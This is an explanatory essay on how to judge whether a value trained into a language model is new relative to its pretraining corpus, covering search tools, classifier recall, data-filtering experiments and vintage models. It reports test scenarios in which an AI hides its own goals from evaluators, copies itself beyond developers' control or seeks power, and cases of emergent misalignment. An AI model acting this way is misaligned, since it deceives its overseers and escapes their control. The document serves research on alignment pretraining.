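# How to tell whether a value trained into a language model is new relative to its pretraining data

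## What it means to ask whether a trained value is new

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers build one in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text called the pretraining corpus, which now usually runs to trillions of tokens. In later, much smaller stages, developers train the model to act as an assistant and to behave in ways they have chosen, such as being honest or refusing to help make a weapon. Even if the finished model is reliably honest, some of that honesty may come from pretraining, because the corpus already contained many examples of honest people and many arguments for honesty. Asking whether a trained value is new therefore means asking how much of it came from the later training rather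 than from pretraining.

### The stages of training

Text is hard to predict without some grasp of what it is about. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a solution. A model can continue it correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. Similarly, in a story that one model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and David, who wants the job himself, gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some understanding of what David wants and what he will do to get it.

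A base model is a model that has finished pretraining but has not been trained to act as an assistant. It continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as if continuing an exam. It can serve as a crude assistant if the preceding text shows it how an assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues describe how Askell and colleagues (2021) did this with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully.

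Post-training makes such behaviour the default. Developers show the model example answers to imitate, then pairs in which one answer is better. They often then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen mix of text.

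Few developers publish what goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the volumes for its family of open models. For the chat model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) they are these:

| Stage | Volume |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens |
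| Further pretraining on long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Example answers with written-out reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens |
| Example answers for chat | 3.4 billion tokens |
| Preference data | about 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts |

The example answers in both steps together amount to less than 1% of the pretraining text. The part obviously related to values is smaller still. About 110,000 of the 2,152,112 prompts behind the chat examples, or 5%, come from datasets that Ettinger and colleagues class under safety. Much of the rest teaches mathematics, programming, tool use and how to follow instructions.

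Midtraining makes the line between "before" and "after" less clear than it looks in the table. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training, so the released Olmo 3 Base model has already trained on assistant-like text. A stricter "before" is the saved copy from the end of pretraining proper, which the institute also releases. Even that copy may have trained on a good deal of web text about earlier chatbots.

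### What counts as a value

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), summarising research on human values, lists six features that all values share. One is that they "transcend specific actions and situations", which separates them from norms and attitudes. The same requirement applies to language models. Here, a value is a stable disposition, shown in choices, to prefer some outcomes or acts over others across varied situations. A model that refuses one request for a poison recipe has not yet shown a value, because it may have learned only to refuse that request.

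The definition includes choices because a model's stated values are a poor guide to what it chooses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) first asks a model which value is more important to uphold in every pair drawn from a set of 16. It then gives the model 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favours some of those values over others, and ranks the values by how often they win. The two rankings can differ. In a review of the field, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that other comparisons of stated and revealed preferences found substantial divergence, and that one study found a model's apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers elicit its values.

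A written dilemma only describes a choice, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model could choose a shorter or longer batch of the same work, such as 20 or 40 temperature conversions, or 20 or 40 crossword clues. Models tended to choose the shorter batch more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when both kinds of work required equally long output. Several models also strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate and remove this effect. A preference that reverses when the options swap places is not stable enough to be a value.

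Many studies rely on a model's answers to questions, which are easier to collect than evidence of its conduct. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) defines a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it, and tracks these averages through post-training over 550 questions on 11 topics. This measures expressed opinion rather than conduct, but it showed that training data can shift a model's values even when nobody chose the data for its values. Llama-3-3B, a small open model, became much more neutral about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks. Both datasets are usually used to teach models to follow instructions. So anyone tracing one of Olmo's values to its source may well need to look beyond the 5% of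 its prompts that have a safety label.

Neither study establishes where the values came from. Wang and colleagues argue that the aversion to tedium has no obvious source in the objectives of post-training, which often rewards tedious work, but without base models to compare, they cannot tell which preferences arose in pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining's contribution to future work.

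### Describing, simulating and holding a value

A language model can describe avarice and simulate a miser without hoarding money itself. It can define avarice well, with examples from Molière and Dickens. It can also write a story about a miser who saves candle ends, waters the soup and lies to his daughter about the money, and keep him in character in scenes that no author has written before. Yet the same model, given a budget to book a family's holiday, can spend the money sensibly.

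Simulating a person with a certain value requires more of a model than having seen text about that value, because the model has to work out what that person would do in a new situation. It does this only when the context calls for such a character. A character whose traits and aims a model has learned to simulate from text is called a persona. A model holds a value itself if it acts on that value by default, when no one has assigned it a character or mentioned the value.

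A model's choices alone do not show that it holds a value, because the model may be playing a persona when it makes them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, first with no persona in the prompt and then under instructions to play various characters, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences correlated weakly and negatively with the default ones (−0.146). Testing the model only under the evil prompt would have given a badly wrong picture of its values.

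The same experiments suggest that held and simulated values share some of the same machinery inside the network. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted its default preferences. When they pushed the activity for one task along that direction and the activity for the other task against it, the share of choices that went to the favoured task rose from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six other personas. If the personas have much of their machinery in common, a held value differs from a simulated one in that the model acts on it without a prompt to do so, so that is the behaviour to test for.

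### Selection and construction

This vocabulary fits base models poorly because a base model has no default character. It writes as whichever character the page is about, whether David or a saint. We can usefully ask whether, before post-training, the model could express honesty in some context consistently enough to count as a disposition, but not whether it "held" honesty.

There are two accounts of what post-training does. In selection, it strengthens a disposition that the base model could already express until it dominates. In construction, it creates a disposition that the base model could not express. For capabilities, the same distinction is called elicitation versus teaching. For example, a base model trained on both good and bad code can write good code, but it often writes bad code because that is the likelier continuation. Training it to write good code therefore elicits a skill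 it already has rather than teaching a new one.

Comparing a model before and after post-training cannot show whether a value is new or was selected from those the base model could already express. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the assistant will work out a probability with dice; if it lands tails, the assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stopped just before the result, while the user was still speaking. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. Post-training clearly changed something, but the base model might also have favoured heads if an earlier paragraph had introduced a scrupulous narrator. In that case, post-training selected a value that the base model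 could already express.

The phrase "could express" is hard to define. A long enough prompt can spell out a value rule by rule, but then the prompt has supplied the value. With enough attempts, a base model will also produce almost any single choice by chance. A usable test must therefore specify how much prompting it allows and how consistent the conduct must be, and reasonable people will choose different thresholds. Some values are also likely to be only partly new. A base model may be able to play a frank friend and a tactful one, but no short description could get it to keep the particular balance between frankness and tact that developers want over thousands of cases.

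### Why the answer matters

People care whether a trained value is new mainly because post-training examples cover few of the situations a deployed model will meet. Suppose the model has already learned a rich concept of honesty from pretraining text about courtrooms, laboratories, marriages and accounting. If post-training only has to select that concept, a modest number of examples may be enough, and the model can draw on the concept in situations the examples don't cover. If post-training has to build the value from the examples alone, they provide little information about how the model should behave elsewhere. Marks and colleagues hold a version of the first view, in which post-training selects and refines one persona from the many learned in pretraining. They predict that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

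The argument assumes that training reuses what pretraining built, but training could instead fit the examples with a narrower rule. Marks and colleagues think reuse is likely because it is simpler, much as evolution adapts an existing limb before growing a new kind. They offer this as a conjecture and say it remains poorly understood how far post-training only elicits what pretraining built. They cite mixed evidence on capabilities. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. What training builds from scratch need not be narrow, either. Networks with no pretraining have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning, though this took a vast number of games. Marks and colleagues expect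 the case for mere elicitation to weaken as post-training grows.

People often argue that post-training cannot have taught a model much because it uses so little data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, identify this as one of the arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining. The argument is weak on its own, because one sentence can specify a policy that appears nowhere in the pretraining corpus, such as refusing all questions about bridges on Tuesdays. A small amount of data suggests that post-training selected something the model had already learned only when the resulting behaviour is too rich for the examples to have specified it.

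The breadth that a value inherits from pretraining is also sometimes unwanted. Models trained to write insecure code can express a wish to harm people, an effect called emergent misalignment. On the selection account, this happens because the examples picked out a malicious character. Other values that developers want may have little precedent in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being switched off, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, among traits that seldom appear in fiction. They propose adding characters with such traits to the training text before post-training begins, which is worth the effort only if developers can tell which values need it.

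### Five meanings of "new"

People who call a trained value new may mean different things, and a value can be new in one sense but not in another.

- A value is new if the pretraining corpus contains no text that expresses it.
- A value is new if post-training had to construct it, because the base model had learned no disposition that training could select.
- A value is new to the degree that it takes many bits to specify for someone who already has the base model, an idea that adapts the measure Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose for tasks.
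- A value is new to the degree that it joins familiar parts in a combination far from any in the corpus.
- A value is new if pretraining documents did not cause the behaviour that expresses it, so that a model trained without them would behave in the same way.

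## New as absent from the text: why a search cannot show it

In its plainest sense, "new" means "not there before", so a trained value is new if no document in the pretraining corpus expresses it. People use the word this way when they call a coinage new because no earlier book contains it. Anyone with the corpus can repeat the search, and can refute a claim that a value is new by producing a document that expresses it. The test involves only text, so nobody has to settle what a disposition is, how training stores one, or how much prompting a base model may have. Developers already have the tools. They routinely search their corpora for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compare models, since a model that has seen the questions gets an inflated score.

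One document is enough to show that a value is present in the pretraining data, but showing that it is absent requires searching every document with a method that would recognise the value in any form. An empty result can always mean that the search missed it. Most of the evidence on how often searches miss things comes from benchmarks, which are easier to search for because a test question, unlike a value, has a definite wording.

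### Searching for wording

The size of a corpus is no longer much of an obstacle to searching it for exact words. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine that uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates the idea with "banana". The word's endings sort into "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana", which puts the places where "an" occurs side by side. Because the list is sorted, finding a phrase takes only a few dozen steps, even among trillions of tokens. The *Infini-gram* indexes cover 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine. It estimates that indexing all of Common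 Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora, would take 1,200 machine-days.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to trace a model's answers to its training data. It searches all the training data of a second-generation Olmo model, 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, for the longest runs of words in the answer that occur there verbatim. It keeps the most distinctive runs, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation, all in about 4.5 seconds. When the model wrote a story in the manner of Tolkien, for example, the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

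Small changes defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, which doesn't change what the program does. The tool still worked on runs of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a variable. Beyond 15 tokens, the new names broke the code into short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first. A moral precept retold with other characters and in another trade is hard to trace for the same reason. Translation makes tracing even harder. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, states that its own scan for runs of eight matching tokens will not find a paraphrased or translated benchmark question. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a corpus in 36 languages, notes that translated questions can escape such scans and still raise a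 model's score.

A looser search recovers some of this. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) represent each word by a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings have similar lists, and accept matches in which a few words are changed, missing or added. Their program searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark questions as present in the corpus. The looser search flagged 36 more, and Yoneda and colleagues confirmed 29 of those by reading them. But the program compares word with word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States", or find a value that takes a whole scene to express.

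Some researchers use these indexes to measure novelty. A text has high n-gram novelty if few of its n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, occur in the corpus. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called the Creativity Index. For a text *x*, let uniq(*x*, *n*) be the share of words in *x* that belong to no run of *n* or more words found in the reference corpus, here 900 million web documents. The index is the sum of uniq(*x*, *n*) over all lengths *n* from some minimum upwards. Human novelists scored 52.2% higher than language models when only exact matches were counted, and 102.5% higher when close paraphrases were counted as well. Measured novelty therefore depends heavily on what counts as a match.

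Novel wording is also probably a poor sign of novel ideas. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers judge expressions from stories by people and by models. The writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty to be not creative about 91% of the time, sometimes because the expression made no sense. Conversely, about a quarter of the expressions that a writer found creative were below average in n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of ordinary sequences of words. A new value can likewise be expressed in everyday phrases.

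### Searching for meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the meaning of a whole passage. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the novelty of a model's output *y* as its distance from the nearest document *d* in the corpus *C*:

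min over *d* in *C* of (1 − cos(φ(*y*), φ(*d*))),

where φ turns a text into its embedding. They cut the corpora of two small open model families into chunks of 512 tokens, fetched the 100 chunks closest to each output, compared these again in finer detail, and divided the result by the score that unseen human writing of the same kind receives.

Davydov and colleagues treat novelty as a matter of degree, so anyone who wants to call something "absent" must choose a cut-off. The result also depends on the measure. By their measure, training models to follow instructions made the output more novel. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, lowered the Creativity Index by 30.1% on average. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results need not conflict, but neither shows that post-training generally adds or removes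 novelty.

The answer also depends on how many matches one checks. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text, and all of its post-training data, for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in other words, and had a language model judge the closest candidates. For problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces, the single closest match was a true duplicate in 28.4% of cases. When they checked the top 100 matches in each dataset, 75.9% of the problems had at least one duplicate. Nearly half the problems would therefore have changed from "absent" to "present" when more matches were checked. The best of the filters that developers normally use removed only 6.5% of these duplicates.

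There is a mathematical limit to embedding search as well. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that an embedding of *d* numbers can return only so many different sets of documents, whatever the query. Suppose that for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n* there is to be some query that ranks exactly those documents on top, with a gap in similarity of at least 2γ between them and the rest. Then

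*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such sets. For a billion documents, sets of 1,000 and γ = 0.1, the embedding needs at least 6,177 numbers. The largest in research use have about 4,096. The theorem does not identify the sets that a given embedding will fail to return. Still, a sermon, a bug report and a divorce memoir that share a value and nothing else look like good candidates, because embedding search mostly groups texts by topic.

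The most sensitive method is to have a language model read each document and decide whether it expresses the value. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this for political leaning in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They didn't have the computing budget to read whole corpora, so they used samples, including 473,837 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus for Olmo 3. On a test set of documents from Dolma, their classifier found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. On news articles, it found 59% of the left-leaning ones and 75% of the right-leaning ones.

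People also sometimes disagree about whether a text expresses a value. Ceron and colleagues had two annotators mark which policies a document supports, and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Readers who disagree about familiar political stances are unlikely to agree more about a newly invented value.

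### What an empty result leaves open

A classifier with 99% recall finds 99% of the documents that express a value. If the corpus contains 10,000 such documents, it misses about 100. At the 81% recall that Ceron and colleagues measured for left-leaning documents, it would miss 1,900. These misses don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the value is present, since the documents found are enough to show that it is, but they matter to a developer who deletes those documents and then declares the corpus free of the value. The missed documents are also unlikely to be a random selection, because they will tend to be the ones that express the value in an unusual way.

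Sampling takes less work but leaves more room for error. If a fraction *p* of documents express the value, the chance that a random million contains none of them is (1 − *p*) to the power of 1,000,000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 in a million, so someone who reads a million random documents and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below that level. In a corpus of 3 billion documents, that still allows about 9,000 that express the value, assuming the reader recognizes every one in the sample. With 81% recall, the limit rises to about 11,100. Even with perfect recall, ruling out a single document at the same level of confidence would require reading 95% of the corpus.

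Documents that rare do exist. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. The search found exactly one such page. A search of a random million of those documents would have missed it about 99.8% of the time.

Classifying every document also produces false positives that somebody has to review. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 30 million documents in a corpus of 3 billion.

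### One value at four levels

An invented value might be that an assistant helping someone make something should leave the last step to that person. For example, it would draft a speech except for the closing line, or plan a garden except for one bed. Whether a large corpus contains this value depends on what we agree to look for.

An exact search for that sentence would probably return nothing, because most sentences of that length appear only once anywhere. By this standard, nearly every value is new, even honesty, if a developer describes it at enough length.

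A search for paraphrases should find more. Parenting guides advise letting the child put in the last piece of the jigsaw, and woodwork teachers remind each other to let pupils make the final cut themselves. It is debatable whether this is the same value, because the advice is about teaching, while the assistant is providing a service to adults who may not want to learn anything. Whether the value counts as present in the text therefore depends on how close a match the reader requires.

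The pretraining data surely contains the ideas that make up the value: that people take pride in what they finish themselves, that help can be stifling, and that whoever makes a thing has a claim on it. There is even a much-repeated story that cake mix sold better once the cook had to add a fresh egg. But if having familiar parts is enough to make a value old, no value that anyone can describe in English is new. One could instead ask how unusual the combination is, but that is a different definition of "new" with its own measure.

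Finally, a text can imply the value without stating it. In a novel, a grandfather might spend a winter building a model boat with a girl and complain that his fingers are stiff whenever they reach the last knot. An embedding search would probably match this page with texts about boats or arthritis, but most human readers would recognize the value at once. A language model might recognize it too if asked the right question, but it would have to be asked that question about each of the 3 billion documents.

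So relative to the same corpus, the value is new at the level of wording, old at the level of parts, and debatable in between. Studies of benchmarks make similar distinctions. *Excess Separability* (2026), for example, separates a test question that appears verbatim, a paraphrase of it, the document it came from, and later discussion of the benchmark, and notes that each raises scores by a different mechanism and to a different degree. It would be sensible to choose the level at which text affects what a model learns, but that requires a theory of how models learn, and the main appeal of this definition was that it didn't need one.

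The definition works best for a value that depends on a unique name. If developers train a model to be loyal to a charity whose name they made up last week, an exact search for the name comes close to showing that no text urges loyalty to it, because such a text would almost certainly include the name. The pretraining data would still contain many texts that urge loyalty to charities in general.

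### Why nearly every value is present

A search for anything looser than exact wording will find most values, because people write so much about values they do not hold. Novelists invent societies with strange morals. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), the courts punish people for falling ill, while embezzlers receive medical treatment and their friends' sympathy. Philosophers set out positions in order to argue against them. The best-known statement of the view that justice is whatever benefits the stronger is in Plato's *Republic*, where Thrasymachus defends it and Socrates refutes it. Critics and campaigners also describe views they oppose, often in more detail than the supporters do.

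Hostile descriptions of a value have to count when we ask what pretraining supplied. Plato was not recommending Thrasymachus's view in the *Republic*, but a model can learn to play Thrasymachus from a book that refutes him. Excluding hostile descriptions would also mean judging the attitude of every text that mentions the value, which Ceron and colleagues' annotators had trouble doing.

Text from earlier AI systems is a newer source of trained values in pretraining data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million web pages and after correcting for detector errors, that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was near zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Most of this text is probably ordinary commercial prose, but people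 also post chatbot conversations in which an assistant acts on its trained values, for example by declining a request or admitting that it is unsure. A value that was absent from every corpus when a developer first trained it into a model may therefore be present in the next model's pretraining data, so a claim that a value is new in this sense needs a date.

Defining a new value as one absent from the text also ignores how much text expresses it. Ceron and colleagues found both left-leaning and right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined. In Dolma 3, 3.84% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, so neither leaning would count as new. Yet across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the training data correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' stances. A correlation cannot establish the cause, but this one suggests that the amount of text on each side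 matters.

### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

The searches described so far require access to the pretraining corpus, but most developers do not publish theirs, as *Excess Separability* points out. This is why researchers keep using the same few open models, above all the Olmo family.

One substitute is to search the public web, but the result does not show whether a model trained on a text. A training corpus can leave out text that is online. *Anti-AI in the Wild* estimates that FineWeb's filters keep only 3.0% of the Nepenthes pages in the web archive. A corpus can also include text that the search misses. Lu and colleagues could not treat GPT-4 like the older models in their study, because OpenAI had trained it largely on newer web text and on private data that lay outside their reference corpus.

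The other substitute is to test the model itself. *Excess Separability* describes a method that compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders. If the published order is clearly more probable, that is good statistical evidence that the model was trained on the file. This method doesn't work for a value, which has no published order. Such methods also can't show that a text was absent from the training data, because a model may have trained on it and kept no detectable trace.

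A developer could search its own corpus and announce the result, but outsiders would have to trust the search, which is risky. For example, Olmo 3's developers checked their training data for benchmark questions, but Spiesberger and colleagues still found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The error came to light because the data was public, and the Olmo team has since corrected it.

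## Making absence true by controlling the corpus

Researchers can build a corpus that leaves a value out and train a model on it, instead of searching a finished corpus for the value. If they also train a second model on text that includes the value, they can see whether that text made a difference, which no search can show. To leave the value out, they can delete every document on a subject or keep only documents from before a certain date, which excludes everything people thought of later. Either way, they have to pretrain a model from scratch, and the cost has limited these experiments to small models.

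### Deleting text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when acting as one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000 to train.

For one of the models, Tice and colleagues first removed text about AI using a blocklist of terms. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to remove a document on their own. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills" or "manipulates" anywhere in the same document. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total amount of data the same.

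They designed the list to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the corpus. Because those documents guided the list's design, catching all of them is weak evidence that it works on the rest of the corpus. Even if the list caught every document in a fresh random sample of 230, it could still miss up to 1.3% of such documents, at 95% confidence. The filter also deleted a good deal of harmless text. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that consists largely of an advertisement for a free networking course, after which the guest remarks that humans would be at war forever with any equally intelligent species.

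Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one set, the AI systems chose the misaligned action, meaning one that served their own survival or power against their developers' wishes, while in the other they chose the aligned action.

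The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the scenarios in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether an effect spread to new scenarios.

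The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with a prompt that assigns them the role of an AI assistant.

| Training text | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
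| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Misaligned documents added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Aligned documents added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |

In the base models, deleting text about AI lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Both changes also lowered the rate on the textbook questions. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate by only six points, and did not raise it on the textbook questions. In Marks and colleagues' account, such documents matter because they shape the character the model later plays as an assistant.

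The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. Tice and colleagues trained each variant only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between runs on the same data. The unfiltered model was also the most prone to pick whichever option came first. Since the test presents each question in both orders, this tendency pulls a model's score towards 50%. The distortion is probably small, because with most prompts the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, the tendency would explain only about one of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered models.

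### The filtered model's remaining 31%

The filtered model chose the aligned action 69% of the time, and a model with no preference would choose it 50% of the time. The filtered model therefore had a clear preference for the aligned action, even though it had read almost nothing about AI systems facing such choices. The other 31% does not show that the filter failed to remove some misalignment. The unfiltered model came close to having no preference.

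The documents the filter missed are unlikely to explain this preference. If they resembled the ones it caught, they should have pushed the model toward the opposite preference. A likelier source is text about people. For example, one question asks what an AI should do if it finds a way to copy itself to a server outside its developers' control. A model that has read about trustworthy bookkeepers and night watchmen can answer that without knowing anything about AI. The wording of the options probably helps too, since many of the misaligned ones openly describe deceiving someone. When Tice and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to answer as a misaligned AI would, it picked the misaligned option 99% of the time.

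So the filter made the subject nearly absent but left much of the value in place, though some of the model's other dispositions weakened. On a standard personality questionnaire, the filtered model's answers in the role of an AI were closer to chance than the other models' answers. Tice and colleagues think it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. If a model trained on filtered text fails to show some value, the reason may just be that it hasn't learned the role it was given.

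The filter also did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their four main models on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. None was consistently less affected than the others. After training on the medical advice, the filtered model generated a recommendation that society strictly enforce gender roles. Evidently a model can take on a harmful character without much pretraining text about harmful AI, and this corpus still described plenty of harmful people.

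### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training. It used example answers and preference pairs modelled on those for Olmo 3, but no reinforcement learning. The model with aligned documents throughout still had by far the lowest rate of misaligned choices. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. These differences persisted through another 728 million tokens of training on Python and multiple-choice questions.

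Post-training hardly changed the filtered model, which stood at 31% on the article questions before and after. Judging by this test, its preference for aligned actions came entirely from pretraining and midtraining. Post-training may still be able to instil such a preference. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in the Olmo 3 data mostly concern misuse and toxic language, whereas their questions are about AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

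Oddly, the model with misaligned documents throughout ended up at 27%, below the unfiltered model's 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress a bad behaviour more easily if the model has learned to represent it clearly. If so, a corpus full of descriptions of a vice can help developers train the opposite virtue, which is another reason to count hostile descriptions of a value when assessing what a model learned in pretraining.

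The explanation can't be complete, because the timing of the documents also mattered. Misaligned documents added only in midtraining raised the base model's rate to 67%, and it was still 47% after post-training. This model was trained on about a tenth as many misaligned tokens as the one that received them throughout. Aligned documents added only in midtraining also had a slightly larger effect on the base model than aligned documents added throughout, but less of that effect survived post-training. Predicting a document's effect therefore requires knowing when the model was trained on it, as well as whether it was. An experiment that tested several amounts of documents would show more than one that compared all with none.

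Developers can cheaply train an existing base model on additional documents, but they cannot remove documents it has already trained on. Testing the effect of a text's absence therefore costs far more than testing the effect of adding more of it.

### Models trained only on old text

A blocklist works only if somebody can list the words that reveal a value. A cutoff date excludes ideas that arose after it without anyone having to recognise them, however they are worded and even if a story only implies them. Researchers call models trained only on text from before some historical date "vintage" or historical language models.

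One of the largest such models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. When The Decoder tested talkie for *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answer was that a second world war was unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A modern model can imitate that opinion on request, but its training data includes what happened in 1939. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) stresses this difference between prompting a model to imitate a period and limiting what it could learn.

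Talkie's most useful feature for research on values is its twin, a second model that Levine and colleagues trained with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on modern web pages from FineWeb. Talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the performance gap.

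Other vintage models have different cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, is a family of four-billion-parameter models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts without hindsight. Such a series could in principle show whether a value becomes easier to train once people have begun to write about it.

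### Leaks past the cutoff

Later text gets into these corpora in several ways. As The Decoder explains, a book from 1925 may have a new preface in its 1960 edition, a library may have catalogued it under the wrong year, and an editor may have added footnotes. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases and deleted the documents it flagged. Talkie's answers still contain information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and some about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

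Researchers measure leakage in two ways. The first is to see how much descriptions of later events surprise the model. If a model assigns probability *P* to a text that is *B* bytes long, its surprise in bits per byte is

−log₂ *P* / *B*.

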